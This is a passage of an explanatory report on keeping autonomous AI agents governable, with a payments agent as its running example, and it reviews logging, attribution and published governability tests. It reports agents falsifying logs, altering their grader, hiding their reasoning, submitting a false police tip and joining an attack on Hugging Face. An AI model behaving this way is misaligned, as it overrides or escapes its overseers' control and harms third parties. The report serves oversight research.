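| Evidence seen | The invoice, order and delivery note; the supplier file as changed at 11:00 | What the decision rested on |
| Policy applied | Payment rules, version 12; amount and account both passed | Why the gate allowed the payment |
| Approver | The employee who accepted the new bank details at 11:00, from a screen that did not show the old ones | Who decided, and what that person could see |
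| Outcome | Entry written at 11:19:58; bank accepted the transfer at 11:20:01 | Whether the payment took effect |

On Thursday, staff can use the approver field to trace the weak point to a screen that hid the old account number. TechFinitive also recommends recording the state before the change and how to reverse it. That record would give staff the supplier's correct account number, though it would not bring the money back.

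Version numbers matter because rules change. If the company raises the payment limit to €20,000 in June, an auditor in August who finds a €14,000 payment from May needs to know which limit applied. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a product that never overwrites the definition of an action. Each change creates a new version, and each log entry points to the version in force at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, is testing the product with customers, but the paper reports no measured results.

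The evidence field should hold the documents or references to them, not the agent's summary. Haryanto distinguishes between facts taken from official records and a model's summaries and inferences. An agent's explanation of its own decision belongs with the inferences. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, quotes Anthropic researchers' conclusion that advanced reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". The wholesaler can still keep the explanation, labelled as the agent's, because it may suggest where to look. If the bank or the gate already checks evidence at the moment of commitment, as Santos-Grueiro proposes, it can save that evidence in the record.

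### Writing the record before acting

In TechFinitive's hypothetical example, a transport system changes its own schedule, and eight hours later staff discover that it is miscalculating customs tariffs. They have to search through separate logs to find out what changed and who authorised it. The article argues that the system should produce this evidence as part of the action, because it is too late to start assembling it during an incident.

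The payments agent's gate should write the entry, wait for confirmation that the log has stored it, and only then forward the transfer to the bank. If that write fails, the gate does not forward the transfer. When the bank replies, the gate adds the outcome to the log.

| What goes wrong | If the gate records first | If the gate pays first |
|---|---|---|
| The log is unavailable | No payment | A payment with no entry |
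| The software crashes between the two steps | An entry with no payment | A payment with no entry |
| The software crashes before the bank's reply arrives | An entry with no outcome | A payment with no entry |

Recording a payment before sending it can leave entries with no outcome, but staff can find these and ask the bank what happened. A payment with no entry is much harder to find, because nothing in the company's records prompts anyone to look for it.

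It is easy to log a decision too late. Haryanto's text requires the system to record each decision before it releases the action, but the paper's sample algorithm releases an allowed action first and writes the log entry at the end of the loop. The algorithm is part of a conceptual proposal and need not be run as written, but a programmer who copied it would build a system in which a crash could leave an action unrecorded.

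The drawback is that a broken log stops the business. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge the same problem with their gate, which refuses any action it cannot check, so an outage causes a series of refusals. The delay is acceptable for invoices due in 30 days. For urgent work, the company could keep a second log on separate equipment, and it need not block harmless steps such as drafting a transfer.

Oswal and Cadeddu make an exception for attempts at actions the gate has no definition for. The gate has already refused these, so a failed log write cannot let anything through. They keep one running entry per type of undefined action in each organisation, rather than one per attempt, because a refused agent may retry so often that it fills the log. A full log would block every payment in a system that records before it acts.

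### Checking that nothing is missing

Writing the log entry before the action covers only actions that pass through a checkpoint. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sets "no agentic act outside the log" as a design target that has yet to be tested. It claims to guarantee only that every action a checkpoint admits carries a verified authorisation, provided that there is a working checkpoint on every path the agent could use. If an agent found a spare bank password and used it to bypass the checkpoints, its payments would not appear in the company's log.

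Payments that bypass the gate would not appear in the wholesaler's log, but they would appear in the bank's. The wholesaler can therefore check that its log is complete by comparing it with the bank's list of transfers, which the agent cannot edit. The gate puts a unique reference in each transfer so that staff can match the two lists. Suppose the wholesaler's log has 40 payments for Monday and the bank's has 41. The extra transfer went out by a route that the gate does not control, and the wholesaler should find and close that route before the next run. A payment that appears only in the wholesaler's log may have failed or may still be in progress. If a payment's amount differs between the two lists, something changed it on the way to the bank.

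Equal totals are weak evidence, since one missing entry and one failed payment would cancel out. The comparison also has to cover a stated period. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an exported log can contain only genuine entries and still be missing some, so their export includes a field for whether the period is complete. If the software can't tell, the field must be "false". They say they got this wrong at first and had to fix it.

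Some services keep no useful record or will not share it, so the company cannot confirm that its own log of actions on those services is complete. Even a complete log does not show that the decisions in it were good, because the €8,400 transfer to the fraudster would match in both lists.

### Two cases of late attribution

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to police.

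The website recorded the tip but not who sent it. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the model said it might have information about the case and left the name and contact fields empty. No one could connect the tip to the model until Anthropic came forward. If the form had identified the sender as an Anthropic test, the police could have asked about it in July.

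Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company notified the police, describes its cases as having minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for a tip that no detective read. The 81 days are still a poor sign for oversight of irreversible actions, because a tip that reached an investigator could have done its harm in the first week.

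Attribution also came late in the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI (2026) states that its security team had noticed unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containment and reconstruction when the two companies made contact. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

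Attribution mattered because only OpenAI could withdraw the models involved. It deactivated the unreleased model, a research prototype, and restricted access to it. By 28 July its review had also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services. Information about the attack was still incomplete. Perez notes that early reports described a single system, while reports published on 26 August described roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack.

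### Altered records and borrowed identities

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. Anthropic has published case studies in which misaligned agents altered records and mislabelled a transcript. The gate and the bank should therefore write the log entries, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to change them.

People can alter logs too. A common protection links each entry to the one before it. The software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

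hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, and H is the function that produces the fingerprint. If someone changes entry 3, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Oswal and Cadeddu also sign each entry with a secret key, so no one without the key can forge a replacement.

Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an insider who controls both the database and the key could still rewrite the history and sign it again. Anyone who holds an earlier copy could see that the two versions differ. If the wholesaler emailed the latest fingerprint to its outside accountant every evening, it would be hard to rewrite any earlier day unnoticed. Customers of Oswal and Cadeddu's system can also export the records and check them with a separate tool, so they do not have to take the vendor's word. None of these measures can correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

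If an agent shares a person's login credentials, every later log attributes the agent's actions to that person. TechFinitive gives the example of a log entry that reads "Petr changed the production configuration" when an agent made the change using some of Petr's permissions. Similarly, if an agent makes a payment with a manager's login, the manager cannot prove that the agent made it, and a dishonest manager could blame the agent for a payment the manager made.

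The remedy is to give the agent its own identity, linked to a named sponsor, so that the company can suspend the agent without locking the manager out of the bank. TechFinitive would limit the agent to actions that the sponsor has delegated, that the sponsor may still take, and that company policy permits. The gate must also establish the agent's identity itself. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if the software accepts whatever name a request contains, the agent in effect chooses its own identity. Their system takes the identity from the credential that secures the connection.

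### The privacy cost of full records

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a decision can expose a lot about other people. The payments log would hold suppliers' bank details and perhaps employees' medical invoices, and the log of an agent that handles email would contain private messages. A log that nobody can alter also makes it hard to honour a person's right to have their data erased.

For undefined actions, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores only the names of the fields, such as "recipient" and "amount". The table has no column for the values because nobody has decided which details are safe to keep. This is sensible for a refused action that had no effect, but it would be useless for a completed payment because the company has to know where the money went.

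For completed actions, the wholesaler could keep the documents in an ordinary store with access limits and a deletion date, and put only references and fingerprints in the permanent log. The fingerprint would show whether someone had altered an invoice. The wholesaler could still delete the invoice when the law required it, but an auditor could then no longer reconstruct the decision in full. A computer can recover a bank account number from a plain fingerprint by trying every possible number, but calculating the fingerprint with a secret key prevents this.

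Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn from published reports. Anthropic left most organisations in its October report unnamed because they asked it to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, it gave less detail about each case. The agencies it notified can check their own records, but other readers mostly have to trust the company's account.

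### When logging only looks like control

A company can keep good records of what its AI models do and still not read them in time. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents as serious as the four.

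The record of the January incident had existed for about seven months by then. It gave Anthropic no control over the model during that time, but it later allowed the company to notify those affected. There is too much material to read by hand, so the search depends on software that can miss things, including a model from the same family as the ones under review. Preparing the material for an outsider exposed the gap, which gives some support to Perez's proposal that regulators and independent evaluators should have an enforceable right to see such evidence.

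Logging therefore gives only an appearance of control when nobody reads the log before the harm can recur, or when the reader has no power to act on it. The same is true for a single catastrophic act. If an agent deletes the last copy of a company's data, the log comes too late to protect that company, though it may help protect others.

Auditing can limit the losses from a repeated error even when each payment is irreversible. Suppose the agent sends a fraudster €8,400 every working day. If someone checks the log each evening for payments to recently changed accounts, the company loses one payment before it can act. If the same log is first reviewed in a quarterly audit after 60 working days, the company loses €504,000. The evening reviewer also needs the authority to suspend payments to a supplier immediately, because the next morning's transfer would still go out if the reviewer could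 only leave a note for an absent finance manager.

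## Tests of whether a system remains governable

A system is governable if the people responsible for it can still prevent, stop, correct and account for its consequential actions. Even if the wholesaler has a gate, a way to revoke the agent's bank credential, a stop command, an approval screen and a log, it still does not know whether they would work together in the middle of a payment run. Researchers have proposed tests of the people in charge, the running system, the model inside it, and a business task from start to finish. Only two of the proposals discussed here have produced measurements, one from simulated robots and the other from small language models.

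### Whether people have real authority

In *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, Howarth (2026) examines authority that grows without anyone deciding to grant it. Staff follow a tool's advice because it is usually right, managers reorganise the work around it, and eventually the tool makes the decision in practice. Howarth argues that delegated action stays governable only under four conditions.

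| Condition | What Howarth requires | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope | A statement of the task, setting, stakes, permitted actions and excluded uses | The agent pays matched invoices up to €10,000 and may not change bank details |
| Renewed check at the point of action | Confirmation that this case still falls within the scope | The gate checks the amount and account again before release |
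| Competent oversight | Someone with the authority, skill, time, information and backing to intervene | A manager who understands the invoices can hold one without asking the sales director |
| Observability | Records of how people used the system and when they overrode it, which lead to changes | Staff review held payments each month and revise the rules |

Howarth would tie the renewed check to triggers such as irreversible effects, unfamiliar cases and objections from people affected, but does not require the check and the action to happen in one step. Conditions could therefore change between the two.

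The most useful part of the paper is its list of ways these conditions fail in practice. In "override suppression", staff are formally allowed to stop the system, but pressure from the organisation discourages them. A clerk at the wholesaler might be allowed to hold a payment but be reprimanded whenever a supplier complains. In "post-incident amnesia", staff handle each failure separately and never change the rules or the training. Howarth sets no pass mark and reports no trial, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same busy manager has enough time.

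Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test that is easier to check from outside. They wrote it mainly for the companies that build the most advanced AI, but would also put it to hospitals, banks and other users. Each organisation would publicly answer three questions:

- Which person inside can stop the system, and who is answerable for letting it go ahead?
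- Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI helps to build new AI faster than people can check it?

For the third question, they want developers to publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance, and to state which checks must finish before the next step. The two times are a warning sign, not a measure of safety, because the length of a review doesn't show its quality. The wholesaler could face a small version of this problem if its vendor replaced the agent's model every month and the wholesaler's checks took six weeks. Each version would then go live before staff had finished checking the last.

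A valid answer must name a person, give a date and a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the organisation must say so. The wholesaler might name its finance manager, state that the manager has been able to suspend all payments since 1 September, and report that staff challenged 12 payments and changed five. It might also admit that nobody has used or tested the stop.

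That answer would be valid even if the stop did not work. A valid answer therefore shows that an organisation has been specific and honest, but not that it has control. Rosenbacke and colleagues call their proposal a start, not a solution, and would rather read an admission of failure than a description of a process. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can come from alert supervisors or from poor controls earlier on. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

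Nobody has yet tried the questions on an organisation. The paper compares them with fifty older arrangements, such as referees, quarantine and bank supervision, which shows that the ideas have precedents but not that they work for AI. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

The essay *Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control* sets a harder test, which is to use each power and see whether it works in time. A revocation must reach the agent's reasoning within one model call of the triggering event. Investigators must be able to reconstruct every step of a decision within 24 hours of a report of harm. The organisation must arrange compensation before the agent may take an irreversible action. A named organisation must also have the practical authority to do all this.

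Requiring a demonstration is an improvement, but two of the thresholds are doubtful. Revocation has to take effect at the bank, not in the agent's reasoning, and a model's account of its own reasoning is too unreliable to support a full reconstruction.

### A score for the running system

These tests examine arrangements that change slowly. In the framework for military agents that also contains the irreversibility budget, Sahoo proposes a Control Quality Score that software would update throughout a mission. It is the lowest of six measures, each between 0 and 1:

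CQS(t) = min(n₁(t), n₂(t), n₃(t), n₄(t), n₅(t), n₆(t)).

| Measure | What it captures | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| n₁, interpretation | How closely the agent's reading of instructions matches what the operator meant | 0.7 |
| n₂, correction | How much the agent changes after a correction, relative to a target | 0.6 |
| n₃, belief | How closely the agent's confidence in key assessments matches the operator's | 0.6 |
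| n₄, budget | The unspent share of the irreversibility budget | 0.3 |
| n₅, synchronisation | How recently the operator confirmed the agent's state | 0.5 |
| n₆, group coherence | The share of agents that respond to test commands and follow their orders | 0.7 |

The score is the lowest of the six measures, so five good values cannot offset a bad one. If five measures were 1 and the sixth were 0, the average would be 0.83, but the score would be 0.

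The score determines what the agents may do. Above 0.8 they operate normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander monitors them more closely. Below 0.6 they may take only reversible actions, and their budgets are frozen. Below 0.4 every action needs explicit authorisation, and below 0.2 the agents go into a predefined safe state, such as returning to base.

Sahoo illustrates the score with the eight drones from the earlier budget example, which are watching a river crossing. The figures come from a worked example, not an experiment.

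| Minute | Event | Lowest measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | Correction | 0.92 |
| 23 | An adversary feeds in false sensor data, and three drones come to believe in a valuable target | Belief | 0.64 |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time away | Belief | 0.58 |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target | Budget | 0.71 |
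| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone | Not stated | 0.86 |

Sahoo does not mention that the rules make part of an agent's budget unusable. The budget measure is 1 minus the share already spent, so it falls below 0.6 once an agent has spent more than 40% of its budget. A drone that has spent more than 2.0 of its 5.0 may take only reversible actions, and waiting does not help because the total spent never goes down. A commander who wanted a drone to have 5.0 to use would have to set the budget at 12.5. The separate budget alert, at 0.3, would normally come too late to be useful, because the restriction starts below 0.6.

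The same rule is too loose for the most serious actions. If a drone with an unspent budget transmitted three weapon-release authorisations, each scoring 1, its budget measure would fall to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4. If the other measures stayed high, the restriction would begin only after the third transmission.

The scenario also contains errors. The score at minute 33 is 0.71 because 71% of the budget is unspent. It can reach 0.86 by minute 45 only if the commander adds to the budget, and no addition appears in the scenario.

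The score falls to 0.58 at minute 28 because belief, the lowest measure at that moment, is at 0.58. Sahoo attributes the fall to the drone that only partly obeyed, but the correction measure is 0.67, so with the same gap in beliefs the score would have been 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed completely. Sahoo also argues that taking the minimum captures the combined effect of two falling measures, but the minimum depends only on the lowest one.

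The score of 0.67 is too high. The drone made 40% of the change the commander wanted, and Sahoo divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6. The result is above the alert level of 0.6, so a drone that ignored most of an order would not trigger an alert on the measure designed to catch this. Elsewhere in the scenario, Sahoo uses the ratio without dividing it, which would give a score of 0.40 at minute 28.

Better formulas could fix these problems, but the belief measure has a deeper weakness, which is that it tracks agreement rather than accuracy. It would stay high if the commander and the drones were misled by the same false data, and it would fall if the drones were right and the commander was wrong.

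One part of Sahoo's proposal would be easy to try. The system occasionally sends the agents "control probes", small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands, and checks whether the agents obey. For example, the wholesaler could tell its agent to leave an unimportant invoice until the afternoon. Disobedience would be a clear warning, but obedience would be weaker evidence, since an agent that postpones one invoice might still resist an order to abandon the whole run.

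### What a benchmark of simulated robots found

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four robot planners in 125 simulated home scenarios, 25 for each of five problems: forbidden actions, changing conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades, and orders from a person to stop or change course. The overall score is the average of four component scores.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Overall score | Orders to stop or change detected |
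|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions the robot can probably carry out | 90% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Aims only to complete the task | 90% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Writes code that combines the robot's actions | 88% | 0.64 | 56% |
| Has added checks on permissions, changes and upgrades | 70% | 0.94 | 100% |

The first three planners look almost equally good judged only by completed tasks. The overall score separates them, but it gives 0.72 to a planner that never detected a person's order. Using the lowest component score instead would not have exposed this, because that planner's lowest was 0.50. Each component also combines several measures, so the minimum reveals a failure to stop only if stopping has its own measure. The individual measure called override integrity is also misleading, because it gave full marks to both planners that detected no orders.

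The planner with added checks completed fewer tasks, and the gap was widest in scenarios where a person intervened. It completed 52% of those, compared with 100% for the two planners that ignored the person. Some of this gap reflects correct behavior, since a robot that stops when told to leaves its task unfinished. The planner also detected every upgrade that arrived during a task and never broke the new permissions, but it scored only 0.32 for adapting its plan afterwards.

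The comparison favours the planner with added checks because Qin and colleagues gave it components that match the problems in the test. They also wrote the rules that define a correct response, and two of the rival planners are simplified imitations of published systems. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery, which they take to mean that those scenarios were too easy. Most importantly, they acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts better control in real use. They propose comparing scores with later incident rates and audit findings, and none of the other tests has passed such a comparison either.

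### Whether a model's errors give a warning

A monitor that watches the model can intervene only if something reveals the error in time. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, therefore defines governability by whether a model's errors are detectable before it settles on an answer, and whether a correction then works. The two answers produce a Governability Matrix:

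| | Correction works | Correction does not work |
|---|---|---|
| The error gives a warning | Governable: software can detect and correct it | Monitor only: a person must approve the action, or software must block it |
| The error gives no warning | Steer blind: nothing shows when to apply the correction | Ungovernable: use outside verification or another model, or do not deploy |

Ruddell uses "commitment" to mean the moment when the model's answer becomes fixed. This moment is measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time, and it comes before the commitment point of a payment.

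Ruddell looked for warnings by tracking changes in a model's internal state while it solved problems with and without misleading guidance. In one problem, the model had to double 8, subtract 4 and multiply the result by the number of steps so far. Ruddell gives the correct answer as 36. The misleading version counted reading the problem as a step, which led to 48.

With the misleading version, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini showed a disturbance at token 37 and settled on its answer at token 94. The 57 tokens in between take one to two seconds to generate on a consumer graphics card, long enough for software to block an action but not for a person to consider it. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the same answer with no disturbance.

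| Model | Warning before the answer was fixed | Did correction work? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 57 tokens | Yes | Governable |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | Yes | Steer blind |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | Not tested | Unclassified |

Three other models could not follow the procedure well enough to be tested for warnings. Phi-3-mini's 57-token warning came when the model always chose its most likely next token. When Ruddell added some randomness to the choice, a warning appeared in only 17 of 50 runs.

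In a separate test of twelve kinds of reasoning, Phi-3-mini, Llama and Google's Gemma-3-4b all failed the same five. When told that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John, all three answered that John is taller. An agent with this weakness could act on contradictory instructions without pointing out the contradiction. These results measure how often models are wrong, but not whether any warning accompanies their errors.

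The evidence for the matrix is thin. The prompt's own definition of a step leads to the answer 48, so the disturbance in Phi-3-mini may reflect a conflict between two readings of the problem rather than an error. Ruddell also concludes that light additional training can neither create nor remove the signal, but the experiment gave that training only to Mistral, which had no signal to lose, so it did not test removal. Ruddell has not published the formulas and sells assessments based on the method. The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internal state, which customers of closed commercial models do not have.

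Even if the findings hold for larger models, a company can still prevent some errors that come without warning. Suppose the payments agent misreads €1,400 as €14,000 and gives no warning. A gate with a €10,000 limit still blocks the transfer. If the agent misreads the amount as €4,100, the limit does not catch the error, but a gate that compares the amount with the order does. A model in the "ungovernable" box can therefore be part of a governable system if controls outside the model can detect its errors. Ruddell recommends outside verification for such cases, and the matrix is most useful as a guide to how much verification a company needs.

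### Testing a whole piece of business

The Agentic Living Lab method of Wang and colleagues, the source of the earlier rule about revocation, tests a whole episode of service, including who authorised the agent, what it promised and what remained unsettled at the end. The paper gives two invented examples of a travel agent that produce the same itinerary at the same price, so a test that compared only those would pass both. In the first, the agent gets approval for the ticket and keeps the provider's confirmation of the traveller's accessibility needs. In the second, it buys the ticket without approval, copies an unverified claim about accessibility and declares the trip complete while an obligation is still open.

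The method sets four boundaries, R1 to R4. The last column lists a suggested test for each, which the wholesaler could run on a copy of its system.

| Boundary | Rule | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A consequential action must pass current checks before the system sends it | Present a payment with an expired approval |
| R2 | A promise becomes a commitment only through an authorised procedure | Have a supplier ask the agent by email to promise early payment |
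| R3 | Revocation prevents new uses of authority but keeps existing obligations | Revoke the agent's authority just after it places an order |
| R4 | An episode counts as fulfilled only when its obligations are settled and someone has accepted the evidence | Withhold the bank's confirmation and see whether the system marks the invoice as paid |

Under R1, each required check produces a pass, a fail or an unknown, and the system then denies, escalates, holds or allows the action. It denies the action if any check fails, and it never counts an unknown as a pass. After a hold, the system repeats every check, so it denies a payment that was waiting for a delivery note if the manager has revoked the agent's authority in the meantime.

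R2 needs support from outside the software, because an ordinary email may bind the wholesaler regardless of its internal procedure. The wholesaler would have to stop the agent from sending such an email, or tell suppliers beforehand which promises are binding.

The method reports outcome, authority, evidence and other results separately, so a good itinerary cannot make up for a missing approval. A simulated approver who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If a simulated person could affect the conclusion, the method requires researchers to justify the simulation with evidence from real people or repeat the test with a different simulated person. They must report it if the result changes direction.

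There are no results for agents yet. The team has released data formats, fixed test cases and a small program that checks some of the rules, and it describes the travel and factory cases as constructed designs. The program can confirm, for example, that an episode with missing evidence does not count as fulfilled, but it cannot measure how often a real agent would cross one of the four boundaries.

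### Which conditions matter

| Test | What it examines | What counts as passing | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howarth | An organisation's delegation to AI | Four conditions hold, with no numerical threshold | No |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Who holds authority | A public answer with a name, a date, a number and an account of the stop | No |
| *Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control* | Revocation, reconstruction, redress and accountability | Each works on demand and within its limit | No |
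| Sahoo | Agents during a mission | A score above 0.8 for normal operation | No, only a worked example |
| Qin and colleagues | Simulated robots under stress | No pass mark; higher is better | Yes, four planners in 125 scenarios |
| Ruddell | A model on one kind of task | Errors give a warning and corrections work | Yes, on a few small models |
| Wang and colleagues | A whole service episode | All four boundaries hold | Only on fixed cases, without agents |

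Most of these tests include a limit on what the agent may do, a person who can intervene and a record of what happened. Qin and colleagues' related work on gates for robots has similar design aims, including interruption, recovery and auditing. Timing also recurs, as a deadline for revocation, the age of the operator's last update or the number of tokens before an answer is fixed.

All of these follow from what it means to be governable. Nobody can tell an unauthorised payment from an authorised one without limits. To prevent unauthorised payments reliably, the wholesaler also needs a control that acts in time and someone entitled to decide how it works. A gate can block a bad payment without a record, but the wholesaler needs the record to account for the payments that went through.

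Other features are useful but not necessary. A gate can work without any warning from inside the model, and a company can be in control without calculating a score or publishing its answers. An outside checker is harder to classify, because the wholesaler could govern its own payments without one, but its suppliers and customers would have to trust the wholesaler's own claim that it does.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws on political theory for six conditions of legitimate authority over AI, and treats each as necessary. An arrangement that fails one has a specific defect that meeting the other five cannot offset, which is a good reason not to average them. One condition, which most of the other tests barely cover, is that people affected by a decision must have a practical way to challenge it. At the wholesaler, these people would include a supplier whose invoice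 the agent keeps rejecting.

None of these sets of tests is sufficient. The questions about authority don't test whether the stop works, and Rosenbacke and colleagues state that a named person cannot shut down a system built to resist shutdown. Sahoo's score has the opposite gap, since it could stay high while the only commander able to give orders was asleep. The living-lab boundaries hold only if every consequential action passes through the checks.

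Combining the tests would close many of these gaps but would not guarantee control. Suppose the payments agent passes all of them, and the sales department then sets up its own agent with an old bank password. The company has lost control of some of its payments, although the first agent has not changed.

### Passing on paper and failing in use

Unregistered agents may be the most common reason a system stops being governable. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a control system limited to the agents it knows about covers only the compliant ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running, though they advise treating the figure as rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. They propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date.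 The register helps only if someone also searches for agents missing from it.

A power can also exist without anyone using it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. If someone had asked who outside the bank could say no to it, the regulator would have been a good answer on paper.

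Sometimes the outside checker can object but cannot prevent anything. Rost gives an example from the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a draft law takes over decisions that belong at a lower level. Even when enough of them object to trigger a formal warning, the European Commission can keep its proposal. Similarly, an auditor who may only write to the wholesaler's board would be unable to stop a bad payment due to leave that afternoon.

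Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. *Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control* argues that a company can meet the literal requirement for human oversight in the EU AI Act with a switch that ends the agent's task, even if nobody can work out afterwards what the agent did or repair the damage. It argues instead for the approach of Britain's financial regulator, which requires firms to set the longest disruption to an important service that they could tolerate, then test themselves against severe but plausible scenarios. For the wholesaler, a comparable test would be to stop the agent during the busiest payment run of the month, while the finance manager is away.

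A test result may not hold outside the test environment either. In Wang and colleagues' factory example, an agent's production schedule satisfies a simple model of a machine but would overheat the machine in a more detailed model, even though the agent is the same. A payments agent could pass a test with a simulated bank that responds instantly, then fail with a real bank that sometimes takes a minute to confirm.

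A test result can also stop being valid as the system becomes more capable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that a widening capability gap weakens oversight most where people have to follow the system's reasoning. The manager's approval passed the test in spring, but after the vendor upgrades the payments agent, it may therefore provide very little oversight, even though the screen, the manager and the rules are the same.

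Finally, the agent may interfere with the test. During the OpenAI evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs, according to a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. When the wholesaler tests its stop command, it should therefore check the bank's records rather than rely on the agent's report that it has stopped.

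## How an organisation can assess delegated autonomy

An assessment of delegated autonomy is a check, made before anything goes wrong, on whether an organisation can still refuse, revoke, interrupt, escalate and audit what its agents do. Nobody has shown that a pass on any published governability test leads to fewer incidents, so an organisation needs evidence from its own systems. The wholesaler could collect it in this order:

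1. List every agent, the credentials it holds or could find, and the effects it can reach with them.
2. Mark the irreversible effects and find the commitment point of each.
3. Write down each agent's delegated authority.
4. Name the person who holds each of the five powers, and a deputy.
5. Exercise each power under realistic conditions.
6. Record the failures, including stops that worked too slowly.
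7. Widen, narrow or withdraw the agent's autonomy.
8. Repeat after any change to the model, the tools or the permissions.

INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) gives companies similar advice and adds that they should ask every vendor what its AI system can do without human approval.

### Listing what agents can reach

*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls an inventory the foundational compliance task for a company that provides agents. The inventory covers the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. It should start from the agent's credentials, because the agent's job description gives only the intended effects. PocketOS's agent was meant to work in staging, but it could reach a credential that allowed it to destroy a production database.

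At the wholesaler, the payments agent has a credential for the supplier file so that it can look up bank details. Staff test the credential and find that it also lets the agent change those details, which nobody intended.

An organisation that lists its agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. Suppose the wholesaler also has a purchasing agent that is allowed to add new suppliers, and the payments agent is allowed to pay only suppliers on file. Each permission looks sensible on its own, but together the two agents can send money to an account that no person has checked.

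Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, worked through a larger example by hand. Five agents with separate duties run a computing system, and an authority orders one workload stopped. No agent could restart the workload alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could. The example is invented and involved no experiment, so the proportion is not evidence about real companies.

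Checking every combination of agents soon becomes impractical, since ten agents can be combined in 1,023 ways. Sahoo and Shenk's analysis suggests a shortcut. If the rules do not depend on which agent is acting, a group of agents can reach exactly what one agent with all their permissions could reach. The wholesaler can therefore imagine a single agent that holds every credential on the list and ask what it could do. Here, the wholesaler would then add a rule that the gate holds the first payment to any new supplier until a person has checked the account.

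Staff then find the commitment point of each effect. This point is least obvious for a change of bank details, which is easy to reverse until the agent first pays the new account and the damage becomes final.

### Writing down the authority

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose two documents for this step. In the first, the Agency Justification Record, the team assesses whether the task needs an agent and states in advance how much better than the current process the agent must be. For an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, the example target is to cut delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed code-review agent fails this assessment because the task has predictable steps and a simpler use of a model would do nearly as well.

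The record also rules out agents wherever "actions are irreversible or high-stakes". This seems to restrict only what an agent may do alone, because the hospital agent's mistakes could injure patients, yet it passes because a clinician must sign off every discharge. On that reading, a payments agent could prepare transfers but not release them, which is stricter than the wholesaler's current arrangement.

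If the agent is justified, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy. It has six parts, shown here with possible entries for the payments agent.

| Part | What it settles | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, and when the agent must give up | Pay matched invoices on time; stop after two failed attempts to match one |
| Authority | What the agent may do, and with how much oversight | See the three tiers below |
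| Information and memory | Which sources to trust, and what to keep | For bank details, trust the supplier file over the invoice |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate, and which tools must not be combined | Never change an account and pay it in the same run |
| Assurance | Monitoring, attack tests and audits | Send fake requests to change bank details |
| Evolution | What to retest after a change | Repeat the tests of every limit after a model upgrade |

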